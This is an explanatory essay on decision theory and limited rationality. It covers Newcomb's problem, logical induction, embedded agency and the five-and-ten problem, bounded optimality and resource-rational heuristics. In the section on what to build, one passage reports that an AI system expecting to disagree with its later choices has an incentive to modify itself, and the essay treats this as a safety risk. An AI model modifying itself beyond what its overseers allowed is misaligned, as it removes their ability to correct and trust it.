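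If winning means doing well in the long run, some methods provably approach the best possible results. But they need many attempts, and an agent may not get another try after a catastrophe. A good track record isn't enough either. Gut feelings may work for judging people but fail for picking shares, so an agent needs some view about why a method worked before relying on it elsewhere. That view can't rest entirely on another track record, or the justification would never end. Finally, some people say a theory "wins" when it gives the answer they find obviously right. Clifton and DiGiovanni say that someone who feels sure that refusing a blackmailer "wins" has an intuition about the case, not an objective measure of performance.

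They conclude that agents also need principles that don't rest on performance, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. One reader replied that the razor serves a practical purpose by picking out the hypothesis that is easiest to disprove next. This may help a scientist with time to run tests, but an agent that has to act today still needs credences.

Demski's standard is a more promising reply. He says a policy wins if it has the highest expected utility by the agent's own prior. Once everyone agrees on the prior and on how the problem arises, this standard gives a definite answer in Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker case and Bomb. Clifton and DiGiovanni could accept that, since their question is where the prior comes from. A causal theorist would still object that the standard is for judging policies, when the question was about acts.

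### What to build

People who disagree about which choice is rational can often agree about which program to build. A causal theorist designing a robot that a predictor will later examine would install a program that takes only box B, because this will cause the predictor to fill it. She would still think the robot irrational when it leaves the $1,000 in the other box. MacAskill recommends using causal decision theory in this way to evaluate rules and characters as well as acts, and expects the best program to be much messier than any of these theories.

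Designers may have to deal with copies as well as predictors. Suppose two runs of the same program must each cooperate or defect, without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. A causal agent defects, because defecting earns it $1,000 more whatever the other does, and so each gets only $1,000. Schwarz would solve this by changing the agent's goals instead of its decision theory. A causal agent that cared as much about its copy's result as its own would cooperate, and one with enough pride would refuse to pay a blackmailer. Such agents would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

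Some differences between the theories remain even for a designer. If a predictor examined a causal agent yesterday, the agent can't fill the box by rewriting itself today, so it has no reason to stop taking both of that predictor's boxes. It would rewrite itself only to deal with future predictions. LessWrong's entry on UDT treats this as a safety problem, because an AI system that expects to disagree with its own later choices has an incentive to modify itself, and self-modification is risky.

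The best program also depends on which other agents it will face. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who threatens $1,000,000 of damage unless her victim pays $1,000, and who makes the threat only if she expects the victim to pay. A program that always pays loses $1,000 every time, while one that always refuses loses $1,000,000 whenever she wrongly expects it to pay. Refusing therefore loses less on average only if she makes that mistake less than once in a thousand times.

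## Reasoning with limited logic, from inside the world

An agent needs credences whatever decision rule it follows, and the laws of probability require more of those credences than any real agent can manage. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. A person who hasn't worked out the digit might sensibly pay 10 cents for the ticket. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, so an agent that obeys those laws must value the ticket at either $1 or nothing.

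*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) derives this from the rule that if A implies B, an agent should be at least as confident of B as of A. If the digit is a 7, mathematics alone guarantees it, so even "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. The agent must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same argument requires the agent to be certain that it isn't. The laws therefore assume logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

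Being unsure of the digit, or of any other logical truth, leaves a person open to a Dutch book. A bookmaker who has looked up the digit sells them the 10-cent ticket if the digit isn't a 7 and buys the ticket from them if it is. The person loses money either way, though their only failing is not having done a long calculation.

Being unsure about a digit of pi is different from being unsure how a coin landed in another room, because thinking alone can reveal the digit. A laptop can find the 87,653rd digit in moments, though no computer could reach the digit whose position is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Some philosophers accept that an ideally rational agent would know even that digit, and that everyone else falls short. This view is consistent, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide now how much to pay for a bet on the digit.

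### Possible as far as the agent knows

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic standard in 1967. An agent needs to give a claim a credence of 1 only when it knows that the claim is a logical truth. Until then, the agent's credences should be consistent across all the possibilities it hasn't ruled out, including some that a better mathematician could rule out.

For someone who hasn't calculated the digit, there are ten such possibilities, and a credence of 0.1 in each is coherent. Credences of 0.2 would be incoherent, because a bookmaker who knew nothing about pi could sell that person all ten tickets for $2 and pay out only $1. The accuracy argument leads to the same conclusion. Whatever the digit is, credences of 0.2 get a Brier penalty of 0.64 + (9 × 0.04) = 1.00, while credences of 0.1 get 0.81 + (9 × 0.01) = 0.90. Once the person calculates the digit, nine possibilities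 are eliminated and the credence in the remaining one rises to 1.

Later philosophers have argued that the Dutch book and accuracy arguments support only this weaker standard. That seems right if the point of those arguments is that an agent could have spotted its mistake from its own point of view. The buyer of the 10-cent ticket couldn't have spotted the mistake without doing more mathematics.

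But Hacking's standard permits too much. Someone with a credence of 0.91 in a 7 and 0.01 in each other digit is also coherent, and could keep the same credences for every later digit, however often they were wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues point out a related gap. A mathematician may suspect that one conjecture implies another long before anyone proves it, but a rule that applies only after the proof gives no guidance until then.

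### Credences as market prices

To fill this gap, Garrabrant and colleagues look at how an agent's credences about mathematics develop over time. All five worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and one of them was Critch, a founder of CFAR. They imagine a market:

1. Each day, a theorem prover publishes everything it has proved so far.
2. The reasoner sets a price between nothing and $1 for each mathematical sentence it is considering. The price is its credence, and it must buy or sell shares at that price. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true.
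3. Traders, which are computer programs, see the prices and decide what to buy and sell. On day *n*, a trader may run only for a time limited by some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³.
4. The reasoner passes the test if no such trader can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount.

A reasoner that passes this test is called a logical inductor. Many sentences may never be proved or disproved, so the test calculates the value of a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the published theorems allow. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

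Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and the prover publishes it as a theorem on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day never risks more than $5. After a thousand days it is $500 ahead, and its gains keep growing, so this reasoner fails.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Say the prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, but nobody can prove either. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10. To pass the test, the reasoner must eventually correct such inconsistencies.

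The standard Dutch book argument rules out any guaranteed loss, even to a bookmaker who knows all of mathematics. This weaker test lets the reasoner lose some money while it learns, as long as its losses to traders that work fairly quickly are limited.

### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm and prove that it passes the test. It lists every permitted trader and limits how much each one can lose. It then combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those further down the list and adding more traders each day, and searches for prices at which this combined trader can make almost no profit. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders must change smoothly with the price. If a trader would buy at one price and sell at a higher one, there is a price in between at which it would do neither.

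Many kinds of good reasoning follow from the test. Prices must settle down, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The prices they settle at obey the laws of probability, so the reasoner approaches full coherence without having to start with it. About a tenth of the known digits of pi are 7s. If that continues and no quick program can predict which digits are 7s, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large *n*. If it stayed at 5 cents, a trader could buy shares at half their average value.

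A logical inductor can also recognise a pattern before the prover confirms it. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. The prover can check the output for each input only by running the program, and each run takes longer than the last. After seeing enough outputs, the inductor comes to expect one of those three well before each run finishes, as a person would.

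A logical inductor's credences about itself are also mostly accurate. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates why this is difficult with a friend who owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that "at 10 am tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%". Being confident at 10 am that the claim is true makes it false, and being confident that it is false makes it true. A logical inductor's probabilities for a series of such claims approach 80%, so closely that it can't tell whether the scanner will find a probability above or below 80%.

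### Why nobody uses it

Garrabrant and colleagues intend the algorithm as a theoretical model, like Solomonoff induction, not as a practical tool. It is extremely slow because it improves only by trying out every possible trader. Its guarantees also hold only eventually, and no program can calculate how long that will take.

To see why, suppose a program could take any theorem and any level below $1, such as 99 cents, and name a day after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. Two computers could then determine whether any given sentence is a theorem. One would search for a proof of the sentence. The other would search for a level that the sentence's price failed to stay above after the named day. One of the two would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below $1. But no general method can determine whether any given sentence is a theorem,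 so the program can't exist.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a limited reasoner can achieve and no useful estimate of how much computation a given task needs. The theory also doesn't address how to spend limited thinking time, because no one can direct a logical inductor to concentrate on one important question.

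A deeper problem is that some of the requirements people have set for a perfect reasoner about mathematics conflict. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen, and their own reasoner meets twelve. One that it fails is that its credence in a true general claim, such as "every number has property P", should approach 1 as it checks more and more cases. This requirement and full coherence in the long run both seem reasonable, but no method that a computer can run, or even approximate, can meet both.

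### Alexei and Emmy

Logical induction deals with an agent that can't work everything out, but a real agent is also part of the world it reasons about. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. He isn't part of the game, so he never has to think about how his own mind works. Emmy is playing real life, so she is part of the world she reasons about.

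AIXI is an agent like Alexei, because its own workings are never part of the environment it acts on. Emmy's position differs in four ways:

- There is no fixed boundary between her and the world. It may contain copies of her, so that it isn't clear which events count as her actions.
- She is smaller than the world, so she can't store a complete and accurate model of it.
- She can reason about herself and change herself. If she builds a more capable successor, she has to trust reasoning that she can't fully check.
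- She is made of parts, which can work against each other. If she sets up a subprogram to make money for some larger project, it may pursue money at the project's expense.

Alexei can compare his options by working out what the game would do if he pressed each button. Emmy will take only one action, and which one is already a fact about her world. If she knows enough about herself to predict it, she has to reason about actions she knows she won't take in order to compare her options.

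### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go with an example that ought to be trivial. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about the money. It knows its own program and the program of its tiny universe, which simply pays out the value of whichever bill the agent takes. The agent chooses as follows:

1. Search for a long time for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*".
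2. If it finds a proof in which *x* is more than *y*, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

It looks as though no such proof could exist, and so the agent should take the $10. But if the search is long enough, it always takes the $5. The culprit is the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0", which we can call S. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S.
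2. The agent will find it and, since 5 is more than 0, take the $5.
3. The first half of S is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
4. The second half is true as well. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this by going through steps 1 to 4.
6. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, any system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.
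7. So S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid, and S is true. The agent still does the wrong thing, because it treats "if I take the $10, I get $0" as a reason not to take the $10, when that sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching longer doesn't help, because it makes the agent more certain to find the proof.

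An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. To calculate the value of taking the $10, it needs its credence in each outcome given that it takes the $10. The formula for that credence divides by the agent's credence that it will take the $10, so if the agent is certain that it won't, the formula divides by zero.

### Attempts to make it take the $10

The agent could look for any proof about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and then take the better action. This works in the simple universe, where the genuine proof is very short. But if someone rewrites the universe's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, and the agent may find the spurious one first.

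Another idea is that no agent can be certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. That avoids dividing by zero, but it can produce strange expectations. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left-hand path. It would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then much else would probably go wrong too. It therefore expects disaster if it goes right, and goes left only for that reason.

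A third solution is for the agent to try every action occasionally, at random, and learn from the results. It would soon learn that the $10 bill is worth $10. But one random action can be disastrous if there is a cliff on the right, and acting at random may not show what would happen if the agent acted by choice. Suppose a predictor also pays the agent $100 times the probability she assigns to its taking the $5. An agent that always takes the $5 gets $105. Since she can't foresee the random choices, an agent that experiments finds that taking the $10 bill earns $5 more on any given day. It therefore comes to take the $10 almost every time. The predictor learns to expect this, so the agent ends up with little more than $10. This is Newcomb's problem again, and a causal decision theorist would say that the agent learned the right lesson.

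Logical induction doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem by itself. Suppose an agent uses a logical inductor's prices to estimate what each bill would bring. Early on, a rich trader offers contracts that value the $10 bill at nothing and are cancelled if the agent doesn't take that bill. The agent sees the low price and takes the $5, so the trader gets its money back and does the same the next day. The trader never loses money on the false estimate, so the estimate can last forever. This simple case can be repaired, but the general difficulty remains, because logical induction tests credences only against what happens.

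The same gap affects functional decision theory, which asks what would follow if a procedure had a different output. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Since the proof in 1994, strict logic has allowed any answer. Garrabrant and colleagues think their reasoner's answers to such questions may be reasonable while a proof is still far off, but they can't guarantee it. There is also no known way to make the reasoner updateless, because it has no suitable prior to go back to. Its early credences are mostly the result of having computed for only a short time.

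*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of choice that doesn't assume logical omniscience. Each hypothesis recommends choices and predicts their rewards. A rational agent tests every hypothesis that a reasonably fast program can compute, and follows those whose recommendations bring the high rewards predicted. A hypothesis that predicted $10 for taking the $10 bill would pass every test. The agent can test each hypothesis less and less often but must never stop, so the theory suits an agent that faces many similar choices and can survive its mistakes. It is much less useful for a decision that comes only once.

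### Not knowing one's own mind

The agent in the five-and-ten problem gets into trouble because it knows its own program perfectly, whereas people have trouble because they know too little about themselves. The commuter should take the umbrella only if their credence in rain is above 0.25, but nobody can tell by introspection whether their credence is 0.24 or 0.26. In a crisis, people may not know what they want, and a tired swimmer may not know whether reaching the far bank is an option. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude in *Decision Theory without Luminosity* that even someone who knew the correct decision theory could not follow it reliably.

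They also argue that following expected utility theory can lead to bad choices under this kind of uncertainty. In their example, Jane has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain, but she gives a probability of only 0.5 to the claim "my credence in rain is 0.5". Someone offers her a bet in which she wins $2 if that claim is false and loses $1 if it is true. The expected value is (0.5 × $2) − (0.5 × $1) = 50 cents, so an expected utility maximiser accepts, but Jane loses $1 because the claim is true.

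If Jane had bet on the rain itself at the same odds and lost, that would have been bad luck, since someone with the same credences could have won, but nobody with her credences could win the bet about those credences. The bet isn't a Dutch book in the usual sense, because Jane would win it in a world where she had a different credence in rain. Isaacs and Levinstein still think a rational agent should never choose an option when its actual credences, utilities and options guarantee that the option will turn out worse than the alternative.

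Their solution is to calculate expected utility only over the possibilities in which the agent has her actual credences, utilities and options. They call such theories "self-confident", and there are causal and evidential versions. In all of those possibilities, Jane has a credence of 0.5 in rain and the bet loses $1, so she should refuse it. The advice is unchanged on questions unconnected with her own state of mind.

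One objection is that Jane can't follow this advice without first knowing her own credence. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that the usual theory has the same problem, since a commuter who can't tell 0.24 from 0.26 can't reliably follow it either. They add that the self-confident version is easier to follow in some cases. This is a fair defence of that version as a criterion of rational choice, but as a procedure it doesn't help Jane, who was already failing to do what it requires.

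### When every hypothesis is wrong

Bayesian predictions are guaranteed to converge on the right probabilities only if the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Emmy can't meet that condition, because a complete description of her world wouldn't fit inside her head.

Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 90% of the time, and gives each a credence of 0.5. The coin is actually fair. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, Bayes' rule makes the agent about three trillion times as confident in the first hypothesis as in the second, because 20% is closer to 50% than 90% is. The agent will now pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on tails, and at that price it loses an average of 30 cents a toss. Its credences are coherent throughout, and more tosses tend to make it even more confident in the first hypothesis.

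An agent could set aside some credence for "something else", the possibility that none of its hypotheses is true. But to apply Bayes' rule, it needs to know how likely the evidence would be in that case, and "something else" makes no predictions. The agent could also add new hypotheses as it thinks of them, though coherence doesn't determine how much credence each one should get.

Logical induction partly solves this problem, because its traders don't need a theory of the whole world. They could bet on sentences about coin tosses instead of mathematics. If heads stayed underpriced at 20 cents, a trader that only bought heads could profit until the price rose. This lets a small agent learn useful patterns without having the whole truth among its hypotheses, although the guarantee again applies only in the long run.

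AIXI has this problem too, even though it considers every environment that a program could generate. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out, no program can generate AIXI's own behaviour. If the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment is therefore not among those the first one considers, and theorems that assume it is included don't apply.

One response is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most direct version, "joint AIXI", which applies Solomonoff's prior to a single sequence containing both its actions and its observations. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail before this paper, which has results both for and against it. Because joint AIXI predicts its own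 actions, it can run into a version of the five-and-ten problem. If it has almost always taken the $5, it has little evidence about what happens when it takes the $10, so its estimate depends mostly on its prior.

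## Standards that count the cost of thinking

AIXI and logical inductors face no penalty for the time or computing power they use, but people and computers do. Suppose a person will win $50 if they pick the right one of two options, and they have an 80% chance of picking it now. Another minute of thought would raise the chance to 84%, but the delay would cost them $3. The minute would add only (0.84 − 0.80) × $50 = $2 to their expected winnings, so they should choose now. If the prize were $100, the minute would add $4, so they should take it.

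Standard expected utility theory leaves out the $3 because it assumes logical omniscience, so its ideal agent has nothing left to work out. The economist Frank Knight noticed the problem in 1921, when he described a boy picking berries who doesn't draw curves to find out when another berry stops being worth the effort. Where deliberation costs more than it is worth, Knight wrote, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Savage pointed out that working out a distant digit of pi could cost more than a bet on it would pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suspected that including the cost of thinking would always lead to a paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

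### Deciding how long to think

The person in the example needed to know that a minute's thought would raise their chance to 84%, and estimating that takes thought too. If the estimate takes ten seconds, it costs 50 cents at the same rate. They must then decide whether it is worth 50 cents to find out whether to spend $3. That decision also takes time, and so on without end.

The economist John Conlisk described this regress in 1996, as the philosopher Brian Weatherson explains in *Knowledge* (2024). If P is the original problem, F(P) is the problem of solving P while counting the cost of deliberation. Solving F(P) also takes deliberation, which creates a further problem, F(F(P)), and so on. Conlisk thought people could ignore these problems after a few steps because they become so convoluted. Weatherson replies that a problem can be convoluted to state and still have serious consequences.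 F(F(P)) may also be harder than P, so anyone who stops there may have made their task harder.

### Settling for good enough

In 1955 the American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed replacing "economic man" with a chooser that has only the information and computing power available to a real organism. He thought such a chooser would often satisfice, which means setting an aspiration level and taking the first option that reaches it. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and can pick one of seven gambles. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the other five.

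How well satisficing works depends on the aspiration level, the score at which the search stops. Suppose someone is looking for a flat, the flats are equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100, and each viewing uses up 2 points in time and trouble. If the best flat so far scores 80, the next one has a one-in-five chance of being better, by an average of 10 points. One more viewing is therefore worth 2 points, the same amount it uses up, so the right aspiration level is 80. If each viewing used up 8 points, the right level would be 60. Someone who held out for 99 would need a hundred viewings on average, which would use up 200 points at 2 points each.

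For this problem, satisficing at the right level is the best possible method. But to find that level, the flat hunter has to know the range of flats on the market and do a calculation. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian say in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that Simon's work is useful for describing how real choosers behave but didn't produce a general method for designing a chooser.

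### Choosing what to calculate

I. J. Good, the statistician who proved that free evidence is worth looking at, proposed a more general standard in 1971. He called ordinary expected utility maximisation type I rationality, and defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) gives a formula for a closely related idea, rational metareasoning. The agent picks the computation *c* with the highest value of

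max over *a* of E_c[*u* | *a*] − cost(*c*),

where E_c[*u* | *a*] is the expected utility of action *a* according to the probabilities that *c* produces. In the opening example, another minute of thought scores (0.84 × $50) − $3 = $39, while stopping scores 0.80 × $50 = $40.

Good applied his idea to chess. With a time limit on each move, a type II program would examine the lines of play that lead it to the best move it could find in time. But identifying those lines may take far longer than examining them. Type II rationality is a clear criterion, but an agent that used it as a procedure would therefore run into the regress.

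Programs can use rules that take less computation. Many chess programs search one move ahead, then two, then three, until time runs out. Another rule is to consider only the next step of thinking, and take it if its immediate benefit is worth more than the effort. This fails when a step is worth the effort only in combination with a later one. Suppose a safe holds $50, its code has two digits, and working out each digit takes $10 worth of effort. With one guess allowed, knowing the first digit raises the chance of opening the safe from 1% to 10%, which is worth only $4.50. Someone who looks one step ahead wouldn't work out the first digit, although knowing both is worth $49.50 and takes only $20 worth of effort.

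### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian apply the standard to programs instead of to single actions or calculations. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, on average, as any other program its machine could run. For a machine M and a set of possible environments **E**, the best program is

*l** = argmax V(*l*, M, **E**), over all programs *l* that M can run,

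where "argmax" means the program that makes the value highest. The value is

V(*l*, M, **E**) = Σ P(*e*) × U(everything that happens when M runs *l* in *e*), summing over the environments *e* in **E**.

The standard needs no separate term for thinking time, because the world keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long will lose on time, so its value is low. For a computer with eight megabytes of memory, at least one program must have the best average results under tournament rules, even though nobody knows which. Some program can therefore always meet the standard. The agent also avoids the regress, because it only has to run its program, not choose it.

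Russell and Subramanian work through a small case in which a machine has three rules for choosing an action. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds, and when it comes, the machine acts on the best rule it has finished.

| Rule | Running time | Quality of its choice | Chance of finishing in time | Value if run alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
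| 2 | 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |

Rule 3 makes the best choices but usually finishes too late, so rule 2 is the better program. Running rule 1 and then rule 2 does equally well, with a 0.5 chance of scoring 0.2 and a 0.3 chance of scoring 0.5, which again gives an expected score of 0.25. In other cases, a sequence beats any rule run alone. In a simulation of a machine that reads postcodes on letters, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware, when letters arrived at the most productive rate.

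Limits can also change which strategies make sense. The two runs of the same program, choosing whether to cooperate or defect, faced a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If two unlimited agents play it for a fixed number of rounds, they defect in every round. Each will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. But Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that near-complete cooperation can be stable if the players' memories are small enough compared with the number of rounds.

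Bounded optimality doesn't guarantee good results. The best program for a weak machine may still play bad chess, and a program that does best on average may do terribly in a rare environment. The designer also has to supply the probabilities P(*e*), so the problem of choosing a prior remains.

### Why the best program is hard to find

Eight megabytes can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits, so nobody can find the best one by trying them all. Even the letter-sorting simulation, with only 40 networks, has about a trillion sequences to consider. Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm that finds the best sequence without checking each one, and it is fast for some simple patterns of deadlines. But in general the problem can be intractable, meaning that the work grows too fast for any computer to handle. John Binder proved this for algorithms that learn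 about deadlines only by looking up the chance that one will fall before a given time. In the worst case, the number of look-ups grows exponentially with the number of rules. A close approximation takes much less work, but designers still have to decide how long to search for a better program, so they face the regress that the agent avoided.

Russell and Subramanian make the task easier by relaxing the standard. They call a program asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well as any rival on the original machine, for all sufficiently complex problems. The designer then may not need to know the deadline. Suppose a program runs the best rule for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then for four, eight and sixteen. All five stages take at most 31 seconds on the original machine, so a machine four times as fast finishes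 them within eight. From then until the sixteenth second, the program's answer is at least as good as any the original machine could have reached. On the faster machine, the program does as well as the best program on the original machine for any pattern of deadlines.

Exact Bayesian updating also quickly becomes unmanageable. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out in *One and Done?* that the work increases in proportion to the number of hypotheses, which can grow very fast. There are over 100,000 ways to sort ten objects into groups, and over three million possible patterns of cause and effect among six variables.

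Shortcuts exist for many problems, but probably none works for all of them. A logic puzzle with a hundred yes-or-no variables shows why. If each variable is settled by tossing a fair coin, the probability that the tosses solve the puzzle is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A quick method for calculating every such probability would therefore also be a quick way to tell whether any such puzzle can be solved, and most computer scientists believe no such way exists. Vul and colleagues cite an argument by Johan Kwisthout and others that even adequate approximations take too much computation. These results concern the hardest cases, and a commuter who sees dark clouds can still quickly revise their estimate of the chance of rain.

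### Resource rationality

Lieder and Griffiths adapt bounded optimality to people, with the brain as the machine. For a single decision, the best heuristic is the one with the highest resource rationality, which *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) writes, in slightly fuller notation, as

RR(*h*, E, B) = E[*u*(result) | *h*, E, B] − E[cost(*t*, *ρ*) | *h*, E, B].

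Here *h* is a heuristic that brain B can use in environment E. The first term is the expected utility of the result. The second is the expected cost of using mental resources *ρ* for time *t*, measured by what the person could otherwise have done with them.

Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, learning and development have usually already found a good heuristic, which people apply instead of solving this equation. They also use the idea to explain why people have goals at all. An unlimited agent would not need goals, since it could score every outcome of every action. People save a great deal of work by picking a goal and planning backwards from it, because they can then ignore most possible actions. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), some recent proposals for aligning AI systems also use resource rationality, because the people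 whose values the systems should follow have limited minds and perhaps inconsistent preferences.

Vul and colleagues' model illustrates the trade-off. A driver must choose between a bridge and a tunnel. They imagine a few possible traffic patterns, drawing each with a probability equal to their credence in it, rather than weighing every pattern. They then take the route that is faster in most of the patterns they imagined. Suppose their credence that the bridge is faster is 0.7. A driver who used the full credence would always take the bridge and be right 70% of the time. A driver who imagines one pattern takes the bridge 70% of the time and is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Imagining three patterns raises this to about 61%.

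Now suppose someone makes many choices of this kind, with every credence from 0 to 1 equally common. They win $1 for each right choice and lose $1 for each wrong one. Carrying out a choice takes five seconds, and imagining one case takes a second. In four minutes, their average results would be:

| Cases imagined per choice | Choices made | Right choices | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 50% | $0 |
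| 1 | 40 | 67% | $13.33 |
| 3 | 30 | 70% | $12.00 |
| 5 | 24 | 71% | $10.29 |

Even with unlimited thought, only 75% of the choices would be right, so most of the benefit comes from the first imagined case. It is best to imagine one case and then move on to the next choice. If each choice took thirty seconds to carry out instead of five seconds, it would be best to imagine five cases, because the extra thought would increase the total time by a smaller proportion.

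The conclusion depends on having plenty of similar choices to move on to. Someone buying the only house they will ever own can't use the time saved to buy more houses, so they should think longer. The model also assumes that cases come to mind quickly and with the right probabilities. If Kwisthout's argument is correct, no method can guarantee this for every problem.

### When ignoring information helps

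The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues defend simple heuristics on different grounds. They judge a method by how well it suits the environment in which people use it, an approach they call ecological rationality. They argue that a method that ignores some information can make better predictions than one that uses all of it, even when using all of it takes no extra time or effort.

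The reason is a trade-off between two sources of error. Suppose a commuter wants to estimate their average journey time on Tuesdays. The true average is 32 minutes on Tuesdays and 29.5 on other weekdays, which makes 30 overall, and single journeys vary around their day's average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The commuter can average past Tuesdays only, or ignore the day and average all weekdays. For either method,

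expected squared error = bias² + variance,

where bias is how far off the method is on average, and variance is how much its estimate jumps around from one sample to another.

| Method | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesdays only, 4 weeks of records | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| All weekdays, 4 weeks | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Tuesdays only, 100 weeks | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All weekdays, 100 weeks | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

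With four weeks of records, ignoring the day of the week gives a much better estimate, because chance variation averages out more over twenty journeys than over four. The two methods are equally good at twenty weeks, and at a hundred weeks ignoring the day gives a worse estimate.

Gigerenzer's best-known heuristic, take-the-best, works in a similar way. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether either is a capital, and moves through the others in order until one separates the cities. Ignoring the remaining clues doesn't reduce accuracy in environments where they can't together outweigh the one that decided. If the clues deserve weights of 4, 2 and 1, for example, take-the-best always agrees with a full weighted sum. But if the weights are 4, 3 and 3, the later clues can together outweigh the first, and take-the-best will sometimes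 be wrong.

Estimating exact weights from a few examples adds variance that simpler rules avoid. *Learning From Small Samples* (Simsek and Buckmann, 2015) found that a few examples were enough for substantial progress in learning rules that use a single clue, rules that consider clues in order, and rules that count all clues equally.

The example undermines the advice to use every detail, but not the Bayesian ideal. An ideal agent with a good prior about how much weekdays differ could still use the information to beat both methods. In the four-week case, the best way to combine the records gives Tuesdays a weight of a third instead of the fifth they get in a plain average, which lowers the expected squared error from 9 to about 8.3. But this improvement is small and requires knowledge that the commuter may not have, whereas anyone can take a plain average.

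### Can any behaviour count as optimal?

In the opening example, the person should stop thinking if a minute's delay costs more than $2, and continue if it costs less. An observer can infer that the delay cost more than $2 if they stop, and less if they continue. Unless somebody measures the cost independently, either choice is consistent with perfect resource rationality.

Critics made versions of this objection in commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's paper. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford pointed out that researchers have no principled way to decide which limits to assume, and that different models assume very different ones. Lieder and Griffiths agree that this is a serious gap, but say that a model's assumptions about limits must be supported by evidence or tested. They also say that they assume people make the best use of limited resources to generate hypotheses about how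 people think, not to prove people rational. They then check each hypothesis against behaviour and revise the model if it fails.

This is a good defence when the prediction comes before the data. In one case, a computer program searched for the best strategy for choosing among bets when looking up each payoff takes effort. It found a heuristic that psychologists hadn't described before, which is to check only the payoffs for the most likely outcome and stop at the first one that is high enough. A later experiment found that people do use it in the kind of problem for which it is best. It is hard to explain away that success by saying that the assumed effort was adjusted to fit the data.

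Other parts of the defence are weaker. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two AI researchers, objected that people often forget things that would be very useful to remember. Lieder and Griffiths answer that human memory may suit the environment in which it evolved, where nobody had to memorise ten-digit numbers. They also argue that a few bad decisions don't refute the theory, because a good heuristic only has to do well on average across a lifetime. Both points are reasonable, but they let a theorist adjust assumptions about the environment as well as the costs of thinking. They also make the theory less useful as advice, because a memory ideal for foraging can still be poor at remembering phone numbers.

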